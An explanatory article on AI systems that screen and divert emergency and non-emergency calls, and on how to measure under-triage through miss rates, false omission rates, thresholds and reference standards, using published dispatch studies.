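# Measuring under-triage when AI systems screen emergency calls

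## How emergency calls are screened and where AI diverts them

Emergency call screening means judging, from a phone call alone, how urgently someone needs an ambulance, the police or a fire crew. Centres that answer numbers such as 911 in the United States and 112 in Europe have long done this with trained staff and written protocols, and in the past few years some have added AI. The software may prompt the staff, rank patients who are waiting, or talk to callers itself and send those who don't seem to need an emergency response to a web page or a recorded report. On 4 December 2026, Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure includes centres that are only considering a system as well as those that run one every day.

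The most important error here is under-triage, which means giving a call a lower urgency than the patient or incident requires. For example, a stroke patient might get a texted web link instead of an ambulance. Such cases are hard to count because the centre usually loses track of the caller when the mistake happens.

### One call, from ringing to response

A dispatcher answers each call to 911 or 112 and sets its priority. Some centres call this person a call-taker or telecommunicator, and some split the job between several people. The dispatcher first needs an address and the type of emergency. *Barriers and opportunities in assessing calls to emergency medical communication centre* reports that in Stockholm, one dispatcher establishes only those two things, then transfers every medical call to a registered nurse. *Implementing a nationwide criteria-based emergency medical dispatch system*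 describes a national reform in Denmark that gave nurses, paramedics and doctors the job of assessing calls, which the police had mostly done before. At Lake County Emergency Communications in Indiana, which answers more than 670,000 calls a year, every dispatcher holds certificates in medical, fire and police protocols.

A dispatch protocol is the set of questions or criteria a dispatcher uses to assign a priority to a call. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review (Bohm and Kurland, 2018), divides medical protocols into two types. Both start by assigning the call to a chief complaint, such as chest pain or a fall, but they differ in who controls the interview.

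The Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS) provides a script for questioning emergency callers. Jeff Clawson wrote the original cards between 1976 and 1979, while working as an emergency medical technician and dispatcher. Each card covered one complaint and listed the key questions, the instructions to give the caller before help arrives, and the dispatch priorities. In today's version, the caller's answers determine a code that includes a letter from A (minor) to E (immediately life-threatening), or O for calls that may need no ambulance. The dispatch centre decides in advance which vehicle to send for each code and whether it should use lights and siren. The system's publisher also sells police and fire versions.

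Criteria-based dispatch gives dispatchers a list of signs to check for and lets them word the questions from experience. *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* covers centres in Copenhagen, Stockholm and Oslo. All three had a protocol for an unconscious patient who is not breathing normally, but each dispatcher chose how to find that out. Some asked whether the patient was breathing normally, while others asked only whether the patient was breathing. People in cardiac arrest can go on gasping for a while, so a caller can honestly answer "yes" to the shorter question and steer the dispatcher away from the right protocol.

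With a script, call-takers ask every caller the same questions, which makes it easier to trace an error to a specific line of the script. Criteria-based systems let an experienced nurse follow up on an odd answer or tone of voice. The scripted MPDS dominates in English-speaking countries, while criteria-based systems are common in western Europe, especially where nurses or paramedics take the calls. *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre* describes both types of system as only moderately good at identifying severe illness or injury.

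A high-priority call gets the nearest suitable crew with lights and siren, while a low-priority call may get an ambulance at normal speed, a later ambulance, or none. The Stockholm centre took about 315,000 medical calls a year at the time of the study and sent an ambulance for around 150,000 of them, so more than half ended without one being sent. Not all of those callers were refused an ambulance, since several people may call about the same patient, but refusing one is an ordinary part of a nurse's job. *Difficult calls to emergency medical dispatch centres* lists the Swedish nurses' options as sending an ambulance, referring the caller, or diverting the caller.

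Diversion means sending a call away from the normal emergency response, for example to a nurse, a voice agent or an online form. The oldest destination is the nurse line, a telephone service where nurses assess callers who do not seem to need an immediate ambulance. The nurse identifies the problem, estimates its urgency and gives advice. According to *The telephone nursing dialogue process*, the usual advice is to go to an emergency department, see a family doctor or other provider, or manage the problem at home. Some emergency centres have clinicians in the same room to do this second assessment. *Clinical Roles in the Medical Communications Centre* (Greene, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews this arrangement, which it calls secondary triage. A nurse who hears something alarming can still ask for an ambulance, a safeguard that a web form lacks. For police and fire services, a low priority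 typically means a later visit or a report that the caller files by phone or online.

### Under-triage and over-triage

Strokes are a good example of under-triage because callers' descriptions often do not sound like strokes. Bohm and Kurland cite a Salt Lake City study in which more than one in ten stroke patients were recorded as "sick person" and another one in ten as a fall. If the dispatcher treats the call as only a fall and sends an ambulance at normal speed, the patient loses minutes that affect the outcome. The call has then been under-triaged, even if the dispatcher asked every question on the card.

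A 99-year-old Milwaukee woman who was attacked in her home waited three hours for police after dispatchers misclassified a 911 call, according to EMS1's *Woman, 99, waited 3 hours for police* (2026). *2 Milwaukee 911 call takers resign after delay in elderly woman’s attack* (Beiermeister and Wirtz, 2026) reports that two dispatchers resigned after the city investigated. The woman's attorneys blame several dispatcher errors for the delay and say they may sue, according to *99-year-old attack victim's attorneys say Milwaukee 911 failures could lead to lawsuit* (Chamraz, 2026). Because human dispatchers also make mistakes like these, any fair test of an AI system has to compare its misses with theirs.

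Over-triage is the opposite error, giving a call a higher urgency than the true need, such as rushing an ambulance to a strained muscle or sending a full fire crew to burnt toast. Bohm and Kurland note that over-triage uses up resources and puts crews at greater risk of injury. Dispatch systems deliberately lean towards it to avoid missing critically ill patients, but the review found no consensus on an acceptable level of over-triage or under-triage.

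AI diversion works against the tendency to over-triage. It is appealing because it reduces the number of calls dispatchers handle, but every additional call it diverts risks turning away someone who needed help.

Both definitions depend on a "true need" that someone has to establish later. Dami, Golay and colleagues (2015), in *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*, used the ambulance crew's assessment. Crews at their Swiss service scored each patient on a severity scale that runs up to 7 for lethal injury or disease. The researchers decided that anyone scored above 3 should have had lights and siren, and they counted a dispatch as under-triage if such a patient got an ambulance without them. The method is simple and sensible, but it needs a crew at the patient's side, so it can't be used when the centre sends a link instead of a crew.

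### Where AI enters the call

Some AI systems only prompt the dispatcher, who stays on the line and makes the final decision. The software transcribes the call live and raises an alert when words in the transcript suggest a particular emergency. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in an overview from March 2025, classifies such tools as decision support. One of its examples is Hamilton County in Tennessee, where keyword alerts go to supervisors, who can then follow the call live. The Seattle Fire Department has used AI on live medical 911 calls since 2023, according to EMS1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026). With these tools, a wrong diversion happens when the software shows no alert or suggests a milder emergency, and a dispatcher who had a doubt dismisses it as a result.

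Dispatchers use risk scores when there are more patients than ambulances. A model estimates how ill each patient is from the age, complaint and answers the dispatcher has recorded, and the dispatcher consults this estimate when choosing who gets the next vehicle. Swedish dispatch nurses have used such a score. The score alone doesn't turn anyone away, but a patient whose score is deceptively low can be harmed by waiting behind people who need the ambulance less.

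Most of the launches reported in late 2026 were voice agents that answer a centre's non-emergency line by themselves. These lines are meant for noise complaints, parking, lost dogs and crimes that are long over. The Salt Lake Valley centre in Utah takes about 850,000 calls a year, about 600,000 of them non-emergency. Its officials say that 70% of the non-emergency calls are routine questions, such as office hours or how to file a police report. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* gave 4 December 2026 as the launch date for an agent that will answer these questions and send information by text or email. *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (Ankeney, 2026) reported that police in Boulder, Colorado, are handing their non-emergency line to "Ashley", an agent that runs on technology from the police supplier Axon.

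The most frequently mentioned system is Ava, made by the Seattle startup Aurelian. More than a third of Washington state's emergency centres used it by the spring of 2026, according to Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin*. In Lake County, Indiana, an agent with that name took more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. Brown County, Wisconsin, which received about 160,000 non-emergency calls in 2025, went live in October, according to WTAQ's *Brown County Public Safety Communications Launches AVA Virtual Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). A Florida police department followed in November, as Cleavenger (2026) reported in *Winter Garden police introduce AI technology to handle nonemergency calls*.

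*Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, a paper hosted by the US National 911 Program, gives the clearest account of how diversion works, though it covers an older and simpler system. (A PSAP, or public safety answering point, is the American term for an emergency call centre.) Its author, Kane, is an operations manager in Arlington County, Virginia, which moved its non-emergency line to an Amazon service in 2023. For about 30 days the service greeted callers, told them to hang up and dial 911 if they had an emergency, and asked why they were calling. Staff then grouped answers that meant the same thing and built a workflow for each common reason.

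A call now runs like this:

1. The caller states a reason, and the software compares it with the phrases on file for each workflow.
2. If it finds a match, it asks the caller to confirm the subject, for instance a storm.
3. A "no" sends the caller to a dispatcher.
4. A "yes" brings the offer of a text message with a link to the county's reporting page.
5. If the caller accepts, the message goes out, the service says thank you and the call ends.

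In that last case, no dispatcher has heard any of the call, and the final decision depends on a phrase match and the caller's own "yes". Other centres add a human check afterwards. Staff in Benton County, Washington, review the agent's summaries, according to Benton County Emergency Services' *Aurelian Call Assistant*. The review can catch an error, but it may be too late for a stroke or an assault.

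The transfer rule protects the caller during the call. Ava passes a call to a person when it detects words such as "injuries", "weapons" or "crash", Milwaukee Magazine reported. In Oregon's Willamette Valley, the official in charge told Norcross (2026, *Have a non-emergency?*) that a gunshot in the background or a caller saying "dispatcher" three times triggers a transfer, and that Ava can pick up anxiety in a voice. The head of the Salt Lake centre described its agent as "set very sensitive". In Clark County, Washington, the details already gathered are transferred with the call so the caller need not start again, according to CRESA's *Meet AVA*.

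These rules work best for callers who know they have an emergency and say so. Someone who dials the non-emergency line has already made a triage decision, which may be wrong. A wife who calls to ask about clinic hours because her husband "isn't himself today" may be describing a stroke without using any alarming words. In Arlington's storm workflow, "there's a tree down on a car" could match the phrases on file whether or not anyone is inside the car. Callers can still opt out at several points, but they have to realise that doing so matters.

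Operators, including Brown County, Salt Lake and the Wisconsin users of Ava, stress in response that people still answer 911 calls. This does limit the danger, since the callers in the worst trouble mostly dial 911. A stronger argument for the AI agents is that they could reduce delays on non-emergency lines. The Willamette Valley centre found that it was leaving non-emergency callers on hold for up to 25 minutes. Someone who called that line with an emergency could have waited just as long, and an agent that picks up at once and transfers well could plausibly get that caller to a dispatcher sooner. A centre could measure whether it does.

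### New Orleans and the filter on 911 itself

In New Orleans, the Orleans Parish Communication District has used an AI triage tool from Carbyne on its emergency line for about two years, mainly for repeated reports of the same car crash. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) reports that the tool takes these calls only if responders already know about the crash, every operator is busy, and the new call comes from within 200 metres of the crash site.

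The agent then tells callers that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the call to the queue for a dispatcher. After a "yes", the agent says that the centre knows about the accident. It asks callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line, and tells the rest that they may hang up. The centre keeps the recording and the usual call data either way.

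The caller makes the final decision by hanging up. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* pointed out that the tool is narrower than some headlines suggested, and its default is the safer one, since callers stay on the line unless they choose to hang up. It can still fail. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.6 hectares, which in a city includes many homes. Someone with chest pain in one of those homes should answer "no", and loses only the seconds the question takes, plus the wait that all the other callers face. The greater risk is a caller who answers "yes" because it is nearly true, such as a driver who has just hit the traffic stopped behind the first crash, or a bystander who assumes the centre also knows about the passenger who walked off and collapsed. Speech recognition can also mishear an accent. The recordings are kept,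 so the district could listen to the callers who hung up and count how many had something new to report.

The district started with crash calls because it wanted a quick return on its investment, its director explained in *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a fact sheet from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. Most centres start with non-emergency calls. The same fact sheet describes a less selective version of the idea for disasters such as a building collapse. The phone system sends every call from inside a marked zone to a recorded safety message, while calls from outside go to dispatchers. The fact sheet doesn't mention asking callers anything, so a person inside the zone with an unrelated heart attack would get evacuation advice.

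### What operators publish

Nearly all the figures published by centres that divert calls measure workload. The Willamette Valley test aimed to have Ava handle 40% of calls, and the official in charge reported 60.7% after about a month. Kane reports 74,601 workflow interactions in Arlington between May 2024 and February 2025, and 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. Under the heading of proven impact, a later NTIA report, from 2025, lists cuts in non-emergency call volume of up to 40% in Jefferson County, Colorado, and 36% on average in Monterey County, California.

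None of this measures missed emergencies, as the Monterey figures show. The county's 911 director reported in NTIA's fact sheet that the AI system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them (30.31%) without a dispatcher. That percentage would be the same whether 30 of those 2,920 callers had a real emergency or none did. If 30 did and the system had correctly passed them to a dispatcher, the count of resolved calls would have been 2,890 and the percentage 30.0%, so catching the emergencies would have looked slightly worse on this measure than missing them.

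Some workload figures can be mistaken for accuracy rates. Officials in Volusia County, Florida, said that the AI agent Ava had successfully resolved 98.5% of non-emergency reports, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*. Because the percentage covers only non-emergency reports, it excludes emergencies that Ava correctly identified and would count an emergency that Ava took for a routine report as a success. The remaining 1.5% is therefore not Ava's error rate.

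The evidence on safety is mostly testimony. Waukesha County's operations manager told Milwaukee Magazine that Aurelian does "a really fantastic job of recognizing actual emergencies". The manager is closer to the calls than any outsider and may well be right, but the statement doesn't include a count of the emergencies that Ava failed to recognise. Arlington's paper, the Willamette Valley interview and NTIA's fact sheet don't include one either. NTIA lists the lack of national standards among the obstacles to using AI well in emergency call centres.

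To measure a system's miss rate, the share of true emergencies that it treats as non-urgent, somebody has to find out what happened to the callers after they hung up. A call log does not contain that information.

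## The rates used to measure under-triage

In *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage of need for an ambulance*, Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022) followed 12,653 adults with suspected COVID-19 who called 999, the British emergency number, in Yorkshire between April and June 2020. Dispatchers without clinical training questioned them using the MPDS's pandemic card. Depending on the answers, the service sent an ambulance immediately, sent one when it was free, or sent none. The researchers linked the call records to national death registrations and hospital data, so they knew what had happened even to callers no crew had visited.

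A call counted as an emergency if the patient died or needed organ support within 30 days. Defining an emergency by a different outcome would have changed every figure below. No AI took part in the triage decisions, but the rates are calculated the same way for any system that sends an ambulance to some callers and not others.

### The two-by-two table

| | Emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
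| Ambulance sent | 1,335 | 9,320 | 10,655 |
| No ambulance | 70 | 1,930 | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,405 | 11,250 | 12,655 |

The total is slightly off because the researchers had to round the counts to the nearest 5 to protect patients' privacy. The 70 missed emergencies are the false negatives (FN). The 1,335 emergencies that got an ambulance are the true positives (TP), the 9,320 unneeded ambulances are the false positives (FP), and the 1,930 callers who neither needed nor got an ambulance are the true negatives (TN). Each of the usual rates is one of these counts divided by its row or column total.

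| Rate | Meaning | Formula | Yorkshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of emergencies that got an ambulance | TP / (TP + FN) | 95.0% |
| Miss rate | Share of emergencies that got none | FN / (TP + FN) | 5.0% |
| Specificity | Share of non-emergencies that got none | TN / (TN + FP) | 17.2% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of ambulances that went to an emergency | TP / (TP + FP) | 12.5% |
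| Negative predictive value | Share of callers without an ambulance who had no emergency | TN / (TN + FN) | 96.5% |
| False omission rate | Share of callers without an ambulance who had an emergency | FN / (TN + FN) | 3.5% |

The same 70 people make up 5% of the emergencies, 3.5% of the callers who got no ambulance and 0.55% of all callers. A press release could correctly report any of these percentages.

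In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) consider predictive values more clinically relevant than sensitivity, because someone making a decision knows the classification but not the outcome. This is a good argument for a dispatcher handling one call, who wants to know how risky it is to send nobody. It is weaker for someone judging a whole system, because a system can miss most emergencies and still have a low false omission rate.

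The 70 are also an imperfect count of under-triage in Yorkshire. The table only separates "ambulance" from "no ambulance", so a patient who needed an ambulance at once but got the slower response counts as a success. The count may also be too high, because some of the 70 may have been dying patients for whom an ambulance was the wrong response, and the researchers could not tell which.

### What published under-triage rates divide by

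Dami and colleagues report an under-triage rate of 4.6% for their Swiss centre, using the crew's assessment as the true need. The centre sent 12,137 ambulances without lights and siren, and crews scored 561 (4.6%) of those patients as severe. This is a false omission rate, or one minus the negative predictive value of 95.4%. But crews found 3,977 severe patients altogether, so dispatchers had under-triaged 14% of all severe patients. The paper also gives the sensitivity of 86%, which implies the 14%, but the conclusion of its abstract includes only the 4.6%.

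*Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval*, a Norwegian study, cites that figure as similar to a Swedish rate of 4.8% but does not give the denominator of either.

*Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers and emergency medical services* (Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues, 2023) also uses the Swiss definition. It analysed 6,416 dispatches around Tampere, Finland, and reports 3% under-triage, although dispatchers had given a non-urgent priority to 126 of the 814 urgent patients, a miss rate of 15.5%. Psychiatric calls are the extreme case, because the dispatch system had no urgent priority for them. All 325 got a non-urgent priority, and crews judged 19 of the patients urgent, so the miss rate was 100% while the under-triage rate was 6%.

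Trauma researchers call this calculation the matrix method, and it can show under-triage rising when the miss rate shows it falling. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team activation criteria in Sweden* compares old and new rules for calling out a hospital's full trauma team. Under the old rules, 50 severely injured patients did not get the full team. They made up 4.8% of the patients without a full team (the matrix method) and 53.8% of the severely injured (the miss rate). Under the new rules, the figures were 7.1% and 49.4%, though both changes were small enough to be chance. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index Multiplied by the Glasgow Coma Scale*, a study of injured children, cites the criticism that the matrix method underestimates under-triage where most injuries are minor, and uses the miss rate instead.

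Papers on language models often divide the number of under-triaged cases by every case in the test set, which gives the lowest rate. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) defines its under-triage rate this way. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model for pediatric emergency triage*, which tested a model on children's visits to emergency departments, does the same for one of its rates. The model put 97 children from the two most urgent of five levels into the two least urgent. That is 0.65% of all 14,832 cases, but 5.8% of the 1,669 children in the top two levels. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* reports under-triage as a share of all cases in one table and as a share of critical cases in another.

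Some definitions also change the numerator. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and suggests that the lowest rate may be low because that study counted only errors that could cause harm. Ranking the tools by these rates would require going back to the counts.

Overall accuracy, the share of all calls classified correctly, is a worse measure of under-triage than any of these rates. In Yorkshire it was about 26%, because so many ambulances went to people who turned out not to need one. Sending no ambulances would have raised it to 89% while missing everyone who needed one.

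In *A classification model for the telephonic triage of low acuity abdominal complaints*, Binks, Wallis and Stassen (2026) built a decision tree to identify South African callers with abdominal complaints who did not need an emergency response. Its accuracy on the test cases was 90.4%. A rule that classed every patient as low-acuity would also have scored 90.4%, because 4,942 of the 5,464 patients were low-acuity. The model classed 415 of the 522 sicker patients as low-acuity, a miss rate of 79.5%.

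In their abstract, Binks and colleagues report a specificity of 50%, which they interpret in the discussion as catching half of the sicker patients. Their published counts don't support that. The 50% comes from the 214 patients the model labelled as higher-acuity, of whom 107 were in fact sicker. Those 107 were only 20.5% of all the sicker patients. Binks and colleagues warn of under-triage and ask for further validation before anyone uses the tool, but without the counts, a reader would think it caught more than twice as many of the sicker patients as it did.

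### When emergencies are rare, or diversion grows

The false omission rate depends on how common emergencies are among the callers. If *p* is the share of calls that are emergencies, then

$$\text{false omission rate} = \frac{(1-\text{sensitivity})\,p}{(1-\text{sensitivity})\,p+\text{specificity}\,(1-p)}$$

Yorkshire's sensitivity, specificity and 11.1% share of emergencies give a false omission rate of 3.5%. If dispatchers triaged equally well but only 1% of calls were emergencies, 100,000 calls would include 1,000 emergencies, and dispatchers would miss 50 of them, still 5%. They would also correctly send nothing to about 16,980 of the other 99,000. The false omission rate would then be 50 out of roughly 17,030, or 0.3%, which is more than 90% lower even though triage is no better.

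The same research team's *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) applied the same outcome to 40,261 people in the region who had called NHS 111, the English line for urgent health problems that are not obvious emergencies. Only 3% of them died or needed organ support. Of the 24,335 callers whom the service advised to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment, 310 did, a false omission rate of 1.3%, compared with 3.5% on 999. But there were only 1,200 emergencies among the NHS 111 callers, so the 310 missed cases were 25.8% of them, five times the miss rate on 999. The comparison isn't exact, since an urgent clinical assessment without an ambulance counted as a success on NHS 111.

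A false omission rate should therefore be read alongside the overall share of emergencies. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* makes this point about two groups of Swedish calls, one with 45% of patients in the most urgent categories and the other with 33%. The simplest benchmark is random diversion, which has a false omission rate equal to the overall share of emergencies. On a non-emergency line where 0.5% of callers have an emergency, tossing a coin to decide whom to divert would give a false omission rate of 0.5%, or a negative predictive value of 99.5%, while missing half the emergencies. Yorkshire's 999 triage did better than random diversion, since the risk was 11.1% among all callers and 3.5% among those it turned away. The difference was smaller for the South African tree, at 9.6% and 7.9%.

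Sensitivity is steadier than this, but it will still differ from one line to another. The emergencies on a non-emergency line are mostly ones that the caller did not recognise, and they will probably be harder for a system to recognise too.

The number of misses also depends on how many calls a centre diverts:

*missed emergencies = diverted calls × false omission rate*

If Yorkshire had turned away 4,000 of the same callers instead of 2,000, at the same false omission rate of 3.5%, it would have missed 140 emergencies instead of 70. The miss rate would have doubled to 10%. A centre that reports a steady false omission rate while diverting more calls is therefore missing more emergencies.

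### Moving the threshold

Many AI systems give each call a score, such as an estimated probability that it is an emergency, and the centre diverts calls that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold diverts more calls but misses more emergencies, so a system's miss rate applies only at the threshold where it was measured. *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model for the TraumaTriage App*, which concerns a tool for ambulance crews, reports potential under-triage of 8.7% if the service accepts 50% over-triage, and 14.8% if it accepts only 35%.

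Researchers often summarise performance over all thresholds with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC is a fair measure of ranking, but it can't show whether the threshold is safe. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every estimated probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though patients at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for treatment.

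NHS 111 graded its advice by urgency instead of using a numerical score, and these grades can serve as thresholds. The table below regroups the published counts under three hypothetical rules for diverting callers: divert only those told to care for themselves, also divert those told to wait for a non-urgent assessment, or divert everyone who was not sent an ambulance.

| Callers diverted | Calls | Missed emergencies | False omission rate | Miss rate | Extra misses per 1,000 extra calls |
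|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care only | 12,925 | 85 | 0.7% | 7% | 7 |
| Also non-urgent assessment | 24,335 | 310 | 1.3% | 26% | 20 |
| Everyone without an ambulance | 36,306 | 750 | 2.1% | 63% | 37 |

The last column is the most useful one for a centre that is thinking of diverting more:

*extra misses per 1,000 extra calls = 1,000 × (increase in misses) / (increase in diverted calls)*

Going from the first row to the second adds 11,410 diverted calls and 225 misses, or about 20 misses per 1,000 added calls. The overall false omission rate in the second row is only 13 per 1,000 because it also includes the lower-risk callers whom the service was already diverting. A manager who saw only the overall rate would underestimate the risk to the newly diverted callers by about a third.

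### How much worse is a miss than a wasted ambulance?

Anyone who sets a threshold has answered this, whether or not they meant to. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since the odds at 20% are 1 to 4. Net benefit applies the same weight to a whole system. With *n* calls and a threshold probability *t*,

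$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Compared with sending everyone an ambulance, triage in Yorkshire avoided 1,930 unneeded ambulances and missed 70 emergencies, or about 28 ambulances avoided per miss. Triage has the higher net benefit only for people who think a miss is less than about 28 times as bad as an unneeded ambulance. That ratio corresponds to a threshold of 3.5%, which equals the false omission rate.

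Many doctors would set the threshold lower. Marincowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which most emergency clinicians would accept a risk of 1% or less of a major cardiac event when sending home a patient with chest pain. By that standard, a miss is 99 times as bad as an unneeded ambulance, and every patient should have been sent an ambulance. That would have taken about 2,000 more ambulances, an increase of 18.8%. But those clinicians could examine the patient and run tests. The harm done by sending an unneeded ambulance also depends on how many crews are free. When every crew is out, sending one to a new patient means another patient waits longer. Several British ambulance services declared major incidents in later waves of the pandemic.

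A single under-triage rate also combines misses of differing severity. The Swiss dispatchers under-triaged 561 severe patients, or 14%, and 446 of these were in the mildest of the four severe grades. The miss rate was 18% in that grade and 2% in the most severe, where some of the cases counted as misses were deliberate decisions for patients who were certainly dead or in palliative care.

Benchmarks for language models have started to count large errors separately. *ELICITED* (2026) uses a five-level hospital scale and defines severe under-triage as placing a patient from the top two levels in the bottom two. The models' ranking changed with the size of error counted, so the model with the fewest errors did not always have the fewest large ones. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), on triage in Nigerian primary care, uses both lenient and strict scoring to catch small errors as well. The lenient scoring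 accepts "refer today" as safe for a patient who needed "refer now". The strict scoring counts that as a miss, which is clearly right for a patient with a stroke.

A centre can combine errors of different sizes into one score by giving each error a weight and adding the weights. Suppose an error of one level has a weight of 1 and a larger error has a weight of 10. A system with 12 one-level errors then scores 12, while a system with five one-level errors and three larger ones scores 35, despite making fewer errors. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the centre should publish them along with the uncombined counts.

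### The minimum to report

Van Calster and colleagues recommend the AUROC, a plot of predicted against observed risk, net benefit over a range of thresholds, and a plot of the scores for patients with and without the condition. They treat sensitivity and predictive values as optional extras. That suits researchers comparing models that produce probabilities. A centre that has already chosen its threshold, or bought a voice agent that gives no score, needs the counts more. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, set out a general checklist for such studies. For under-triage, a report should give at least:

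- the four counts in the two-by-two table, with the definitions of an emergency and of a diverted call
- the number of callers whose outcome nobody knows
- the miss rate and the false omission rate, each with a confidence interval
- the share of all calls that were emergencies and the share that the system diverted
- the extra misses per 1,000 extra calls diverted, if the threshold can move
- the misses by severity and by group of callers, since women in Yorkshire had higher odds of being missed than men

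Confidence intervals matter because test sets often contain few emergencies. *On-Device ECG and Vital-Sign Prediction of 24-Hour Mortality and Unplanned ICU Admission* describes a model that missed one of 11 heart attacks of a serious type, a miss rate of 9% with a 95% interval that extends up to 41%. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), the four leading set-ups made no severe under-triage errors on a test set with 26 emergencies. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 13%.

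Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to have at least 100 to 200 cases of the condition in a validation study. On a line where one call in 200 is an emergency, a study would have to establish the outcomes of about 20,000 calls to find 100 emergencies.

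## Deciding which diverted calls were emergencies

To count missed emergencies, researchers need a reference standard, a later finding they can use to decide whether a call was an emergency. It could be the ambulance crew's opinion, a stay in intensive care or a death certificate. Researchers have not agreed on a standard, and choosing a different one can greatly change the miss rate even if the triage stays the same.

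In Geneva, the nurses and paramedics who answer emergency calls decide whether to send a doctor with the ambulance. Chappuis, Deham and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency physician's dispatch by a paramedic-staffed emergency medical communication centre*, compared 97,861 of these decisions with the crew's severity score, on the same scale that Dami and colleagues used. The results depended on which patients were counted as needing a doctor. Counting everyone at level 4 or above gave the dispatchers a sensitivity of 36.2% and a false omission rate of 15.7%. Raising the cutoff to level 5 changed these to 64.4% and 1.3%.

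### What the crew finds on arrival

A crew's severity rating comes from a trained person who has seen the patient, but it is partly subjective. Level 5 means an acute threat to life, which most crews would recognise. Level 4 means a condition that could make vital signs deteriorate, and two paramedics could easily disagree about that. Chappuis and colleagues therefore recommend level 5 for comparing centres. But a stroke patient who is breathing normally may only be rated level 4, and would then no longer count as an emergency. Crews also know whether they drove to the patient with lights and siren, which may influence their rating.

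The rating describes the patient when the crew arrives, and by then the danger may have passed. In Geneva, dispatchers sent a doctor to more than half of the choking patients whom crews later rated below level 4. Chappuis and colleagues suggest that bystanders had cleared some of these patients' airways before the ambulance arrived. Those calls count as over-triage, even though sending a doctor to someone who is choking is the right decision.

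Hospital records can also hide an emergency when the ambulance crew treats the patient successfully. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) points out that a severe allergic reaction calls for a fast ambulance but often needs little hospital care once the crew has treated it. Judged by hospital records alone, the fast ambulance would look unnecessary. A model trained on those records could learn from the good outcomes that such calls are safe to divert, even though the patients did well because an ambulance came.

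Vital signs are a less subjective standard. The National Early Warning Score gives up to 3 points for each of six measurements (breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, blood pressure, heart rate and consciousness), with more points the further it is from normal. Patients on oxygen get 2 more points, and a total of 7 or more means high risk. Hoikka, Länkimäki and colleagues (2016), in *Medical priority dispatch codes*, calculated the score for 12,729 patients in northern Finland and found that dispatchers had given a non-urgent priority to 32% of those at high risk.

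Patients with the same readings always get the same score, but crews don't always record every reading. Finnish crews had not written down an exact breathing rate for 56.6% of patients. When Hoikka and colleagues counted every missing reading as normal, they found that dispatchers had under-triaged 9.2% of all patients. Among the 4,122 patients with complete readings, the figure was 18.5%. The true rate is probably between the two, because crews take more measurements when a patient looks ill.

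Some emergencies barely affect the vital signs. A patient with a stroke or a heart attack can have a low score, while someone with a chronic lung disease may have a raised one on an ordinary day. A centre that relied on the score alone would count some diverted stroke calls as correct decisions. Children need a different standard, since the score is for adults.

### What the hospital records show

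Treatment is an intuitive standard because an emergency is roughly a case where someone has to act quickly, but the result depends on which treatments count. Waalwijk, Lokerman and colleagues (2021), in *Priority accuracy by dispatch centers and Emergency Medical Services professionals*, studied 114,459 injured patients in the Netherlands. They counted those who went to intensive care, had an emergency procedure such as brain surgery within 24 hours, needed a breathing tube before reaching hospital, or died within 24 hours, and 2.9% qualified. Spangler and colleagues used a much broader list of ambulance treatments, including putting in a drip or recording a heart trace, and 77.3% of their Swedish patients received at least one.

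Treatment also depends on the patient reaching someone who can provide it. If a centre diverts a caller with a heart attack and nobody ever recognises it, the caller gets no treatment and so would not count as a missed emergency.

A hospital diagnosis is the obvious standard for a single condition, such as stroke. It establishes what the patient had, but not how urgent it was at the time of the call. Waalwijk and colleagues used trauma registries for a second standard, an injury severity score of 16 or more. Dispatchers gave the highest priority to 82.5% of patients who met it and 83.8% of those who met the treatment standard. The two standards agree well for major trauma, where severe injuries usually need intensive treatment, but they might not for seizures or chest pain.

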